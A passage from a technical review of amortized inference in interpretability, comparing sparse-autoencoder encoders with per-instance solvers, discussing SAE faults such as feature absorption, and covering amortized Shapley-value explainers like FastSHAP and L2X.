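| SAE | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Deeper encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Per-instance solver | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The solver was no more interpretable than the SAE, and its reconstructions were worse. The solver was most likely a poor one, and a poor solver can hide an amortization gap. It took only 100 steps per batch, while ISTA needed about 95 even on the toy problem with three directions. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the result to suboptimal training. The reconstruction errors also aren't quite comparable, because the solver used about half as many features per activation as the SAE.

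The deeper encoder's result is more informative. It reconstructed the input better than the SAE while using fewer features, and it also computes them in one pass, so the result is evidence against the single linear layer more than against amortization. O'Neill and colleagues say the deeper encoder's advantage still needs explaining.

Researchers preferred simple encoders partly because they worried that a powerful one might extract features that the language model doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues argue that their scores refute the assumption that interpretability requires a simple encoder. But the scores only measure whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active, so a feature can score well even if it plays no part in the model's computation.

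### Newer encoders and stronger solvers

Mendoza-Smith ran a cleaner comparison in 2026 by changing the solver and keeping the dictionary frozen. The comparison used TopK SAEs with 64 active features. The new solver was orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best matches the residual, refits the coefficients of all the directions chosen so far, and repeats until it has chosen 64. The score is the share of its performance that the language model keeps when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

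The main dictionaries each had 16,384 directions in 2,048 dimensions. Unusually, each direction had only a few nonzero coordinates, to save storage. For comparison, Mendoza-Smith also trained small dictionaries of ordinary directions.

| Dictionary | Qwen2.5-3B, encoder → solver | Llama-3.2-1B, encoder → solver |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 directions, 7 nonzero coordinates each | 0.828 → 0.901 | 0.608 → 0.726 |
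| 16,384 directions, 102 nonzero coordinates each | 0.919 → 0.933 | 0.758 → 0.798 |
| 816 ordinary directions | 0.945 → 0.952 | 0.873 → 0.880 |
| 240 ordinary directions | 0.906 → 0.909 | 0.767 → 0.772 |

The solver gained the most with the large dictionaries and almost nothing with the small ones. The small ones have fewer directions than dimensions, so the rank argument does not apply to them and we should expect a small gap. The comparison is not perfectly fair, though, because the encoders for the large dictionaries had to measure along the dictionary's own directions, while those for the small ones could learn separate weights. These results also don't measure the gap of an ordinary large SAE.

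Several tests suggest that better reconstruction often doesn't mean better features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a much larger synthetic test, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated and others form hierarchies (a "dog" feature can be active only when "animal" is). *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) predicts the largest amortization gap under these conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 directions and five kinds of encoder. One kind used matching pursuit both during and after training. Matching pursuit is a simpler relative of Mendoza-Smith's solver that does not refit earlier coefficients.

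The matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed activations even better and recovered features even worse. The SAEs apparently used the accidental overlaps between directions to fit each activation more closely.

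The pattern also appears in a real model. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compares matching-pursuit SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with standard SAEs that had equally many active features. The matching-pursuit SAEs again reconstructed better, but they did worse when a classifier had to detect a concept from one or 16 of their features. They also showed more feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its role. Chanin describes this as an informal analysis of a few training runs.

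A little extra inference may work better than a lot. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin reports that an AI agent raised the best F1 on the synthetic benchmark from 0.88 to 0.97, partly by adding a few ISTA-like steps to the encoder. Using more than three steps led to overfitting, and results on language models have so far been mixed.

One other number from the benchmark bears directly on the theorem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained supervised probes to detect the 4,096 most frequent features, and these reached an average F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for their best SAE. A probe of this kind is also one linear measurement followed by a threshold. So at least for detecting common features, the form of the encoder was not what held the SAEs back. With labels to train on, the same form did much better. (The F1 score ignores errors in a feature's strength, which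 the three-vector example suggests are the first to appear.)

If the problem lies in training, it might help to improve how the dictionary is learned as well as the inference. Vafaii and colleagues built a method that does both. It has no encoder, solves for each activation's features iteratively, and adjusts its learning rule so that it does not learn rare features more slowly than common ones. On Gemma-2-2B, with 524,288 directions, the method scored 0.827 on a test of changing one attribute of an entity without disturbing others, against 0.748 for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data. Its lead in detecting concepts from a single feature was smaller, at 0.789 against 0.774.

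Iterative inference alone does not explain these results. A second iterative method in the same comparison, which learned its dictionary with a standard optimizer, scored 0.685 and 0.751, below the one-pass SAEs on both tests.

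## Whether the encoder or the dictionary fails on new combinations

An SAE learns its encoder and dictionary together, so either can cause a wrong answer. The encoder might assign bad coefficients to good directions, which is an amortization gap. Or the dictionary's directions might be wrong, and then even a perfect solver would give a wrong answer. Two papers from 2026 disagree about which matters more. In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu attribute several well-known faults of SAEs to the shared encoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues tested SAEs on new combinations of features and mainly blame the dictionary.

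### Four common faults

Researchers use the word latent for one direction in the dictionary together with its coefficient. Ideally, each latent would stand for one feature. Sun, Wang and Hu study four ways in which latents fall short:

- Dead latents never activate, or almost never. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity.
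- Dense latents are active on a large share of tokens, although most features should be rare.
- In feature splitting, several latents divide up one feature, and each is active on only some of its occurrences.
- In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over from a general one. For instance, a latent for "starts with S" may be active on most words that start with S but not on "short", which has a latent of its own.

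Absorption, one of the four, lowers the training loss even when inference is perfect, so the encoder is not its obvious cause. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions g and s, both of length 1, and the activation on the word "short" is g + s. With one latent per feature, the coefficients add up to 2. If the dictionary instead has a latent that points along g + s, a single coefficient of about 1.41 reconstructs the same activation, which cuts the sparsity penalty on that word by almost 30%. The post *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* gives a more general version of this argument. A per-instance solver minimizes the same loss, so it would use the merged latent too. *A is for Absorption* (2024) traces absorption to hierarchies of features like this one, and reports it in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones.

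Splitting a feature into several latents can leave the loss unchanged, whether an encoder or a solver does the inference. In the form of splitting that *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) defines, the latents all have the same direction, and only one is active whenever the feature is present, with the coefficient that a single latent would have had. Mencattini and colleagues also attribute image features breaking into pieces to the loss. Their SAE still encodes in one pass but takes neighbouring patches into account, and it recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings.

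Dense latents may reflect something real in the model. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace that dense latents occupy and retrained the SAEs, which suppressed new dense latents. Some of the original dense latents had recognizable functions, such as tracking a token's position.

Dead latents fit the encoder explanation best. The encoder might never give a useful direction a positive coefficient, and a solver could then use that direction. But changes to training have removed most dead latents without changing the type of encoder. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and only 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents after two changes. The encoder started as a transposed copy of the dictionary, and an extra loss term trained dead latents to reconstruct what the others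 missed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that some "dead" latents in their synthetic benchmark activated, but very rarely, and suspect that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

### Less amortization, fewer faults?

Sun, Wang and Hu tested their explanation by varying how much the encoder contributed to inferring the coefficients. They compared an ordinary SAE with a semi-amortized version, which added a few ISTA-style steps, and a non-amortized one, which solved for the coefficients from scratch. All three used the same dictionary, with λ adjusted so that each had about the same number of active latents. They report that less amortization significantly reduced several of the faults.

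The figures below are second-hand, taken from Paper Notes' unofficial summary, *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*. The splitting score is the gain in F1 when a classifier detects a concept from two latents instead of one. The absorption score reflects how often related latents are active while the concept's main latent is inactive. Lower is better in every column.

| Model and SAE | Inference | Reconstruction error | Dead latents | Splitting | Absorption |
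|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK | Refinement | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | Grouped encoders | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Refinement | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The TopK encoder on Pythia is a strange baseline because it reconstructs worse than a constant. Under the usual normalization, an SAE that always output the average activation would have an error of 1, and this encoder's error is higher. Refinement may have repaired a badly trained encoder, which would tell us little about its effect on a good one. The Gemma SAE is a fairer test, but its fall in absorption from 0.923 to zero is puzzling, because a solver should still use any merged latents in the dictionary. Perhaps the absorption score also counts other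 encoder errors.

Extra refinement did not keep reducing the faults. For another SAE in Paper Notes, going from 5 steps to 50 cut reconstruction error from 0.477 to 0.046, while absorption rose slightly, from 0.110 to 0.121. The amortization gap also shrank during training, but the faults did not. Sun, Wang and Hu see this as evidence that a low average loss doesn't guarantee clean features. That seems right, but it also weakens the case against the encoder, because faults caused by the gap should shrink with it.

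Vafaii and colleagues report other mixed results. Solving from scratch made splitting worse for a TopK SAE on Gemma and increased the number of dead latents for a standard SAE on Pythia. But less amortization on Pythia-160M generally improved scores when researchers used the latents to change the model's output.

Sun, Wang and Hu also propose a faster compromise, the Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE). Paper Notes describes four steps:

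1. Train an ordinary SAE.
2. For each latent, collect the activations on which it is active, scale them all to length 1, and average them. The latent's angular variance is 1 minus the length of this average. It is near 0 if the activations all point the same way, and larger if they are diverse, which may mean that the latent mixes several meanings.
3. Sort the latents by angular variance into eight groups.
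4. Give each group its own encoder, copied from the original, and its own limit on how many latents can be active (for example 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1). Then continue training, with one dictionary for all groups.

Every latent in an ordinary SAE already has its own row of encoder weights. If the group encoders are also single linear layers, separating them adds no capacity, and the real changes are the separate limits and the extra training. LocA-SAE is still a one-pass tool, but on Pythia it had fewer dead latents, less splitting and less absorption than refinement did. So at least some of these faults can be fixed without per-instance optimization. But fewer faults didn't guarantee more useful features. Vafaii and colleagues point out that on Gemma, LocA-SAE had no dead latents but scored below a standard SAE when classifiers used its latents to detect concepts.

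### Withholding one pair of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues asked what happens when known features appear together for the first time. Their smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. The training data contains features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The test is to decide whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5 when features 1 and 3 appear together.

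The directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ from the earlier example lie at 120 degrees to each other and sum to zero. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be the strengths of the features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the feature is active. A linear probe for feature 1 can be perfect on the training pairs. It needs a response of 1 to d₁ and 0 to d₂, so that its output on the first pair is exactly z₁. Since the directions sum to zero, its response to d₃ must then be −1. This causes no errors on the second training pair, because feature 1 is absent there and the output is never positive.

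On the withheld pair, the probe's output is z₁ − z₃, so it underestimates feature 1 whenever feature 3 is present. Its accuracy drops from 100% to 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. All the errors are misses, which are worse than false alarms if feature 1 is something dangerous. A solver given the three directions gets the withheld pair right, because it treats each activation separately and does not depend on which features usually occur together.

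SAEs also failed in the three-feature setting, even when Barin-Pacela and colleagues fully supervised them. When the researchers added a layer of 256 units to the encoder, it recovered the features almost perfectly on the training pairs, but it assigned every activation from the withheld pair to a combination it had seen in training. In terms of the earlier decomposition, the bigger encoder reduced the capacity term but left the shift term. So for this tiny problem, the encoder can fail on a new combination even if it handles all the old ones.

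### Swapping the encoder and the dictionary

In the larger experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used between 50 and 10,000 synthetic features, usually with 10 active at once. When feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. They measured recovery by the average correlation with the true features, as in the earlier synthetic tests. They also trained a simple classifier on each method's codes to predict whether feature 1 was above 0.5.

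| Dictionary | Inference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | FISTA | Accuracy about 0.97 on new combinations at every size |
| Learned by alternating with FISTA | FISTA | Accuracy 0.92 on new combinations up to 500 features; recovery falls to about 0.3 by 10,000 |
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | Recovery of about 0.15 to 0.4; no consistent advantage over raw activations |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | About the same recovery as the SAE encoder |
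| None | Linear probe on raw activations | Accuracy 0.83 on new combinations up to 500 features |

FISTA with the true dictionary shows that the activations contain enough information. Running FISTA with the SAE's dictionary tests for an amortization gap, and most of the performance loss remained in this test. Starting FISTA from the encoder's answer instead of from zero (a warm start) gave the same result after 100 rounds, as expected, because the objective has a single minimum. With 10 rounds or fewer, the warm start helped a little for TopK SAEs and hardly at all for the others.

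The learned directions were the main problem. With 5,000 features, their average cosine similarity to the true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35 (1 would be a perfect match). Correcting the lengths of the learned directions made no difference.

At 5,000 features, the best λ for FISTA on the SAE's dictionary raised recovery from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with about 0.95 for the true dictionary. Better inference alone therefore closed roughly a fifth of the difference, and a better dictionary would have to close the rest. This comparison isn't quite complete, because it doesn't include an encoder trained to work with the true dictionary at this scale. If such an encoder also did badly, as the three-feature example suggests it might, both the encoder and the dictionary would need fixing.

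Two experiments with 100 features are an exception that favours the encoder explanation. In one, a TopK SAE learned directions with a cosine similarity of 0.93, and FISTA with this dictionary reached a recovery of about 0.87 on new combinations. In the other, the TopK encoder levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations. If the two experiments are comparable, the amortization gap was the larger problem once the dictionary was good.

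With 100 features, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples raised recovery by FISTA with a learned dictionary from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and TopK SAEs barely improved even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse. But the experiments that varied the number of features used only 5,000 training examples. With 10,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature appeared in about five examples, so dictionary learning's failure there is hardly surprising. It may work much better at the same size with the amounts of data that people use for real SAEs.

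Barin-Pacela and colleagues have described their results differently in two versions of *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, they write that hybrids "progressively undo amortization" and recover performance on new combinations. In a revised version, they conclude that replacing the encoder does not close the gap, although they note in an appendix that the hybrids close part of it. The numbers above fit a partial recovery.

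### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods by how well a classifier could use their codes. On eight text-classification datasets, with activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 16,384 directions, the average accuracies were:

- 95.79% for FISTA with a learned dictionary
- 95.62% for a linear probe on the raw activations
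- 94.63% for a TopK SAE

FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by between 0.31 and 2.24 percentage points, and beat the probe on six. These results do not test new combinations, because the test texts resemble the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of natural-language concepts. The results also do not show whether the gain over the SAE comes from inference or from the dictionary, because FISTA learned its own dictionary. They do show that per-instance inference is practical at this size. FISTA's 0.17-point advantage over a plain probe is too small to justify the extra computation if classification is the only goal.

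### Whether the two papers conflict

Both groups kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced or refined the encoder's codes, but they measured different outcomes. Sun, Wang and Hu counted faults on real activations, without knowing the true features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how well the codes matched known features. When the dictionary's directions are wrong, a solver can revive dead latents and reconstruct activations better without matching the real features any better. This fits Vafaii and colleagues' description of one of Sun, Wang and Hu's results, in which extra refinement of one type of SAE improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well the latents predicted concepts.

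The encoder could also be responsible for the bad dictionary, because the dictionary adapts to it during training. Suppose two perpendicular features are both present with strength 1, and the encoder activates the latent for the first but misses the second, so the squared error is 1. Turning the active latent's direction about 6 degrees towards the missing feature, along with its encoder weights, lowers the error to 0.80. On inputs where the encoder activates both latents, the same turn adds an error of only 0.02. For smaller turns, the reduction is even larger relative to the added error, so training moves the latent's direction away from the correct one and towards a mixture of the two features.

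*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that this happens in simple TopK SAEs when K is smaller than the number of active features. The correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum of the training loss. A solver limited to the same K would also have to leave features out, so the proven problem isn't specific to one-pass encoders. But an encoder that misses features because of interference should also push training away from the correct dictionary, even when K is large enough.

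The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. In the experiments with 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that alternating FISTA with dictionary updates learned better directions than most SAEs did, as we would expect if weak encoders make dictionaries worse. However, the two methods also update the dictionary differently, so the encoders may not explain the difference. And the TopK SAE learned good directions despite its one-pass encoder.

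At this size, the errors were easy to repair. Starting from the TopK SAE's dictionary and learning further with FISTA raised recovery from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of updates. Starting from a random dictionary took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. With 5,000 features or more, neither starting point led to a good dictionary.

### Realigning a dictionary after a shift

A change of language or subject can also make a dictionary fit badly, because the model may then use different directions. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure this by finding the subspace that a dictionary mainly covers and projecting new activations onto it. The loss is the average squared length of whatever lies outside the subspace. It has two parts:

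loss = loss of the best subspace of the same size + extra loss from using a different subspace

The explainer can reduce only the extra loss. For example, suppose activations in a plane have an average squared size of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, and the explainer can cover only one direction. The best choice is the first axis, which leaves a loss of 1. If the explainer's direction is 30 degrees off, the loss is 1.75, so the extra loss is 0.75. Lim and colleagues proved that the extra loss is always between two multiples of the squared distance between the explainer's subspace and the best one, so bringing the two together is enough to remove it.

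Their Geometry-Adaptive Explainer does this without retraining the SAE. It estimates the subspace that the new activations occupy, rotates the dictionary into it while changing the directions as little as possible, and refits the directions with a penalty for leaving the subspace. It needs only unlabelled activations, and each step has an exact formula. The encoder stays fixed, so each input still activates the same latents with the same strengths. In tests of whether the explanations reflect what drives the model's output, the method matched or beat every training-based alternative, including full retraining on the new data.

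Changing the dictionary alone produced these gains, which suggests that the dictionary is an important source of failure after a shift. But Lim and colleagues point out that latents may not keep their meaning even when their coefficients stay the same. A latent now adds a different direction to the reconstruction, so a label written before the shift may no longer fit.

The projection loss also does not measure an encoder's mistakes, because a projection always uses the best possible coefficients. In the three-feature example, the dictionary covers the whole plane both before and after the shift, so both parts of the loss are zero on the withheld pair even though the encoder gets that pair wrong.

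## Networks that predict which inputs mattered

Attribution explainers are easier to check than SAEs. If an input has only a few parts, we can calculate the exact Shapley values and compare a network's predictions with them, which measures the amortization gap directly.

### The Shapley values of three words

Suppose a classifier scores how positive a phrase is, with 0 as neutral, and we want to explain why "not very good" scores −12. We first run the classifier on every subset of the words.

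| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −6 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 24 |
| not, very | −6 |
| not, good | −18 |
| very, good | 36 |
| not, very, good | −12 |

Now imagine revealing the words one at a time in a random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word appears. "Good" comes first in a third of the orders and raises the score by 24. It comes last in another third and lowers the score by 6. In the remaining third it comes second, and it adds 36 if "very" came before it but subtracts 12 if "not" did. Its Shapley value is therefore

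24/3 − 6/3 + 36/6 − 12/6 = 10

The same calculation gives −26 for "not" and 4 for "very". The three values add up to −12, the score we wanted to explain.

For an input with d parts, the Shapley value of part i is the sum, over every subset S that leaves out i, of

[|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where v is the model's output on a subset and |S| is the number of parts in S. Each additional part doubles the number of subsets. A table with 12 columns has 4,096 subsets, which is manageable, but an image cut into 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹.

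### Training without exact answers

FastSHAP does not need exact values because it uses a result that Charnes and colleagues published in 1988. Among all scores with the right total, the Shapley values predict the model's output on subsets with the smallest weighted squared error. In the example, they predict −26 + 10 = −16 for "not good", where the classifier gives −18. The prediction for "very good" is much worse (14 instead of 36), but no other three numbers that add up to −12 give a smaller weighted error across the subsets.

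Jethani and colleagues turn this into a training loop:

1. Pick a training input, a class and a random subset of the input's parts.
2. Have the network predict a score for every part, and spread any error in the total evenly over the parts.
3. Add up the scores of the parts in the subset, and compare the sum with how far the model's output on that subset differs from its output on no parts at all.
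4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference.

Most classifiers cannot handle missing parts, so FastSHAP by default first trains a surrogate model to reproduce the classifier's predictions from partial inputs.

With enough data, a large enough network and perfect training, the predictions would be exact. Otherwise there is a gap. If the predicted scores have the right total, the gap is proportional to their squared distance from the Shapley values. With three parts, it is a third of the sum of the squared errors, so a network that predicted −23, 4 and 7 in the example would have a gap of (9 + 9)/3 = 6.

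The original tests used tables with 12 to 96 columns. On three of them, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per prediction to match one pass of FastSHAP, while the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. With more evaluations, these samplers converge to the exact values and become more accurate than FastSHAP, so FastSHAP still had an amortization gap. On the 12-column table, evaluating all 4,096 subsets of columns would have given the exact values.

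Jethani and colleagues could not calculate exact values for images, so they ranked the patches by importance and checked how well a classifier did without the top patches and with only the top patches. When both methods used the same surrogate, FastSHAP did better than KernelSHAP on the first test (0.51 against 0.61 on photographs from the Imagenette dataset, where lower is better) but worse on the second (0.79 against 0.82, where higher is better). KernelSHAP used its software's default number of samples, which later work suggests is far too few for 196 patches.

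### Learning from noisy answers

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, use ordinary regression instead of a special loss. They give each training input one rough sampling estimate of its Shapley values and train a network to predict the estimates. It might seem that the network would learn the errors too. But if the true score is 10, and the estimates for four very similar inputs are 4, 7, 13 and 16, the single prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, 10. More generally, if the estimates are unbiased,

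average loss on noisy labels = average loss on exact labels + variance of the labels

The network does not affect the variance, so the network that minimizes one loss also minimizes the other. Training on more examples would not remove bias, however. If the estimates averaged 12, the network would learn 12.

Noise in the labels slows training. For a linear model, Covert and colleagues proved an upper bound on the excess loss that grows with the variance of the labels and is inversely proportional to the number of training steps. When noise dominates the bound, doubling the variance doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same value.

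The tests used images of 196 patches, with KernelSHAP at a million samples per image as the reference. A network trained on labels computed with 512 samples each was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 20,000 samples. For training sets of 250 images or more, the network beat running KernelSHAP separately on each image with the same total computation. FastSHAP did about as well as the regression method for the same computation.

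More accurate labels can be worse for training. Of the three kinds of estimates that Covert and colleagues tried as labels, those from SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator, had the lowest squared error, but the network trained on them did worse than the labels themselves.

Squared error can also be a poor guide to a network's usefulness. Covert and colleagues applied their method to Banzhaf values, which weight all subsets equally, and to LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction. In both cases, the networks had lower squared error than their noisy labels but ranked the patches less accurately. A few images had much larger values than the rest and dominated the loss, so a network could get a low loss by predicting roughly zero for the others. Rescaling every image's label vector to the same length improved the rankings, at least when the labels were noisy, but introduced some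 bias.

The networks remained accurate on images they had not seen in training. But those images came from the same dataset, so the networks were not tested under distribution shift.

### Heartbeats and synthetic signals

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a slow and a fast version of its explainer on the same cases. Both explain classifiers of time series, such as heart recordings, by scoring whole regions of the signal, for instance the sharp spike in each heartbeat. The slow version estimates a two-level form of the Shapley value by sampling, and fills each missing region with a plausible generated signal. The fast version is a network trained to predict the slow version's scores.

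The table gives the rank correlation between each region's score and the change in the classifier's output when a generated signal replaces that region.

| Data | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | 0.556 |
| Synthetic signals plus other inputs | 0.921 | 0.694 |
| Heart recordings | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| Heart recordings plus age and sex | 0.657 | 0.533 |

The loss was small on the main set of heart recordings and much larger on the synthetic signals. With age and sex included, there were only 20 cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. The fast version was also better than the slow one at finding the regions cardiologists marked in the main set, scoring 0.648 against 0.587.

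An earlier FastSHAP-style network failed on the synthetic data, with correlations of −0.183 and 0.003. Menadjiev and colleagues had filled the missing regions with pieces of other signals during training but with generated signals during testing, and they suspected that this mismatch caused the failure. Training the network with generated signals hardly changed the results (−0.195 and 0.014). They concluded that the classifier's response to generated regions was close to noise on this data, so a one-pass network had little to learn from it.

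But the newer network reached 0.556 on the synthetic signals, so there was something to learn. It differs from the earlier one in its architecture and training targets, and it also receives a measurement of how the classifier's output changes when parts of the signal are covered. That measurement requires extra classifier runs for every query, so a pure one-pass tool would not have it.

All these scores depend heavily on how the test removes a region. When the test replaced regions with a neutral filler, the slow version's score on the synthetic signals dropped from 0.872 to −0.184, a far larger change than amortization caused.

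### Inputs unlike the training data

Direct tests of distribution shift are rare. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023), researchers trained a sentiment classifier and its explainer on Yelp reviews, then explained the classifier's predictions on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The explainer's scores took 0.017 seconds per text to compute and had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with reference Shapley values. The scores carry some information, but the correlation is too low to trust the ranking of words in any one sentence. Some of the disagreement may come from the reference values, which were estimated by sampling. The researchers advise against explaining predictions on unfamiliar data without checking the results.

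The direction of the shift may also matter. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes a test of a simpler kind of explanation, a linear model that imitates a network's house-price predictions. The training data covered only the middle 80% of incomes. The linear model's fidelity was stable on the richest tenth but dropped sharply to 0.289 on the poorest, where the network was highly nonlinear. A linear model fitted to the poorest tenth might have done badly too, so we cannot attribute the whole loss to shift.

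In Lim and colleagues' toy experiment with an SAE, the loss grew steadily as they moved the inputs further from the training data, but real shifts may not follow such a regular pattern.

### Predictions hidden in explanations

Some attribution tools select a few important parts of the input instead of scoring every part. A selector network picks the parts, and a predictor network classifies the input from those parts alone. Training both together seems sensible because the predictor should succeed only if the selector picks the parts that matter.

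Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a serious flaw in this method. They trained L2X, a tool of this type, to select just one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits, although one pixel can't contain enough information to do this. The selector had access to the whole image, so it could recognize the digit and pick a pixel whose position stood for the answer. The predictor had learned this code, so its accuracy was high even though the selected pixels didn't show which parts of the image mattered.

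This follows from the training objective. Jethani and colleagues proved that when a jointly trained tool is penalized for each part it selects, the best solution is to select at most one, provided that the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many parts as classes. Such tools also tend to leave out inputs that only decide which other inputs matter. For example, a blood test might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The selector can use the blood test to choose between them without selecting the test itself. In three synthetic datasets with an input of this kind, L2X selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

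Their check, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator network to classify inputs from random subsets of their parts. Since the evaluator never sees the selector's choices during training, it cannot learn a code. When given the single pixels L2X selected, the evaluator identified the digit only 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues then built a tool, REAL-X, whose predictor also learns from random subsets. On REAL-X's selections, its own predictor was 93.8% accurate and the evaluator was 86.7% accurate. Two radiologists compared selections from four tools on chest X-rays and ranked REAL-X's best almost every time.

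The amortization gap can be close to zero in cases like L2X, because the empty explanation is nearly optimal for the loss. But the shared networks are still part of the cause, because the code comes from training a selector and a predictor together on many images. A search that explains one image with a fixed predictor cannot create the code. FastSHAP avoids the problem because its surrogate learns from random subsets before the explainer is trained.

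EVAL-X doesn't detect every empty explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that explains film-review classifications by picking the words most strongly associated with the predicted label, which is its only information about the model. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, which was above the cutoff, so the explanations weren't flagged as encoding the prediction. A word such as "awful" is evidence of a negative review, so EVAL-X can use it even if the model relied on something else.

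### Scores without a reference answer

Newer tools are not always compared with exact values. Pan, Moniz and Chawla trained an explainer by reinforcement learning in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (2024, published at IJCAI 2025). The network outputs a probability of keeping each patch of an image. During training, they sampled selections of patches with these probabilities and rewarded each selection with the classifier's output on the kept patches, divided by the number of patches.

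Removing patches in the new explainer's order of importance, starting with the most important, lowered the classifier's average accuracy to 0.322, compared with 0.459 for FastSHAP. But the new explainer was trained on 1.3 million images and FastSHAP on 50,000. When both were trained on 50,000 images, the new explainer still did better on this test (0.357, where lower is better), but it did slightly worse than FastSHAP when the least important patches were removed first (0.689 against 0.708, where higher is better).

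The reward also does not match the attribution that Pan and colleagues define, which is an average over all selections weighted by reward. Apart from the regularization terms, the reward is highest when the network always makes the single best selection, so a perfectly trained network would not output the average. Pan and colleagues also suggest training the explainer jointly with the classifier, which could bring back the problem of encoded predictions.

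In *KONTOGRAPH*, Abolfadl (2026) gives an example of an agreement score that turned out to be meaningless. KONTOGRAPH flags possible money laundering in simulated bank payments and explains each alert by pointing to suspicious links in the payment network. Finding these links by search took about 576 milliseconds per explanation, but the system had to decide within 200, so Abolfadl trained a network that imitates the search and takes 2.4 milliseconds. Over 57 alerts, the average overlap between the two methods' top five links was high, at 0.904, but their rank correlation was near zero, at −0.038.

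Both figures were artefacts. The median alert had one candidate link, so the two methods had to choose the same one and the overlap was automatically 1. Correlation is undefined for a ranking of one item, and the software recorded it as 0. Alerts had so few candidates because the detector gave its highest scores to payments to new recipients, who had almost no history to search. Abolfadl recommends reporting agreement separately for each number of candidates.

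## Networks that turn a description into a direction

An attribution explainer explains predictions a model has already made, whereas the hypernetworks in this section take a description of a concept, such as "the country a city is in", and output directions in activation space. People can describe far more concepts than anyone could include in training, so the main question is how well these networks handle concepts they were not trained on.

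### From a search to a prediction

The per-instance method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains a subspace for one concept on swaps like the earlier one between Einstein and Curie. For the concept "country", the base prompt might be "Vienna is in the country of" and the other prompt "I love Paris", and a successful swap changes the model's answer from Austria to France. The changed activation is

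h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh)

Here h is the activation on the base prompt, h′ is the activation on the other prompt, and the rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. DAS runs the model with the changed activation, measures the error in predicting "France", and adjusts R to reduce that error while keeping the model's weights fixed.

A swap that changes a city's country should not change its latitude. The RAVEL benchmark therefore averages how often a swap changes the targeted attribute and how often it leaves an untargeted one unchanged. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50%. MDAS, the best earlier method on RAVEL, trains DAS on both requirements together and always swaps at the last token of the entity's name.

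In *HyperDAS*, Sun and colleagues replace the search with a network that takes four steps for each query:

1. A transformer reads the description and attends to the model's activations on both prompts.
2. It scores every pair of tokens, one from each prompt, to decide where to copy from and where to copy to.
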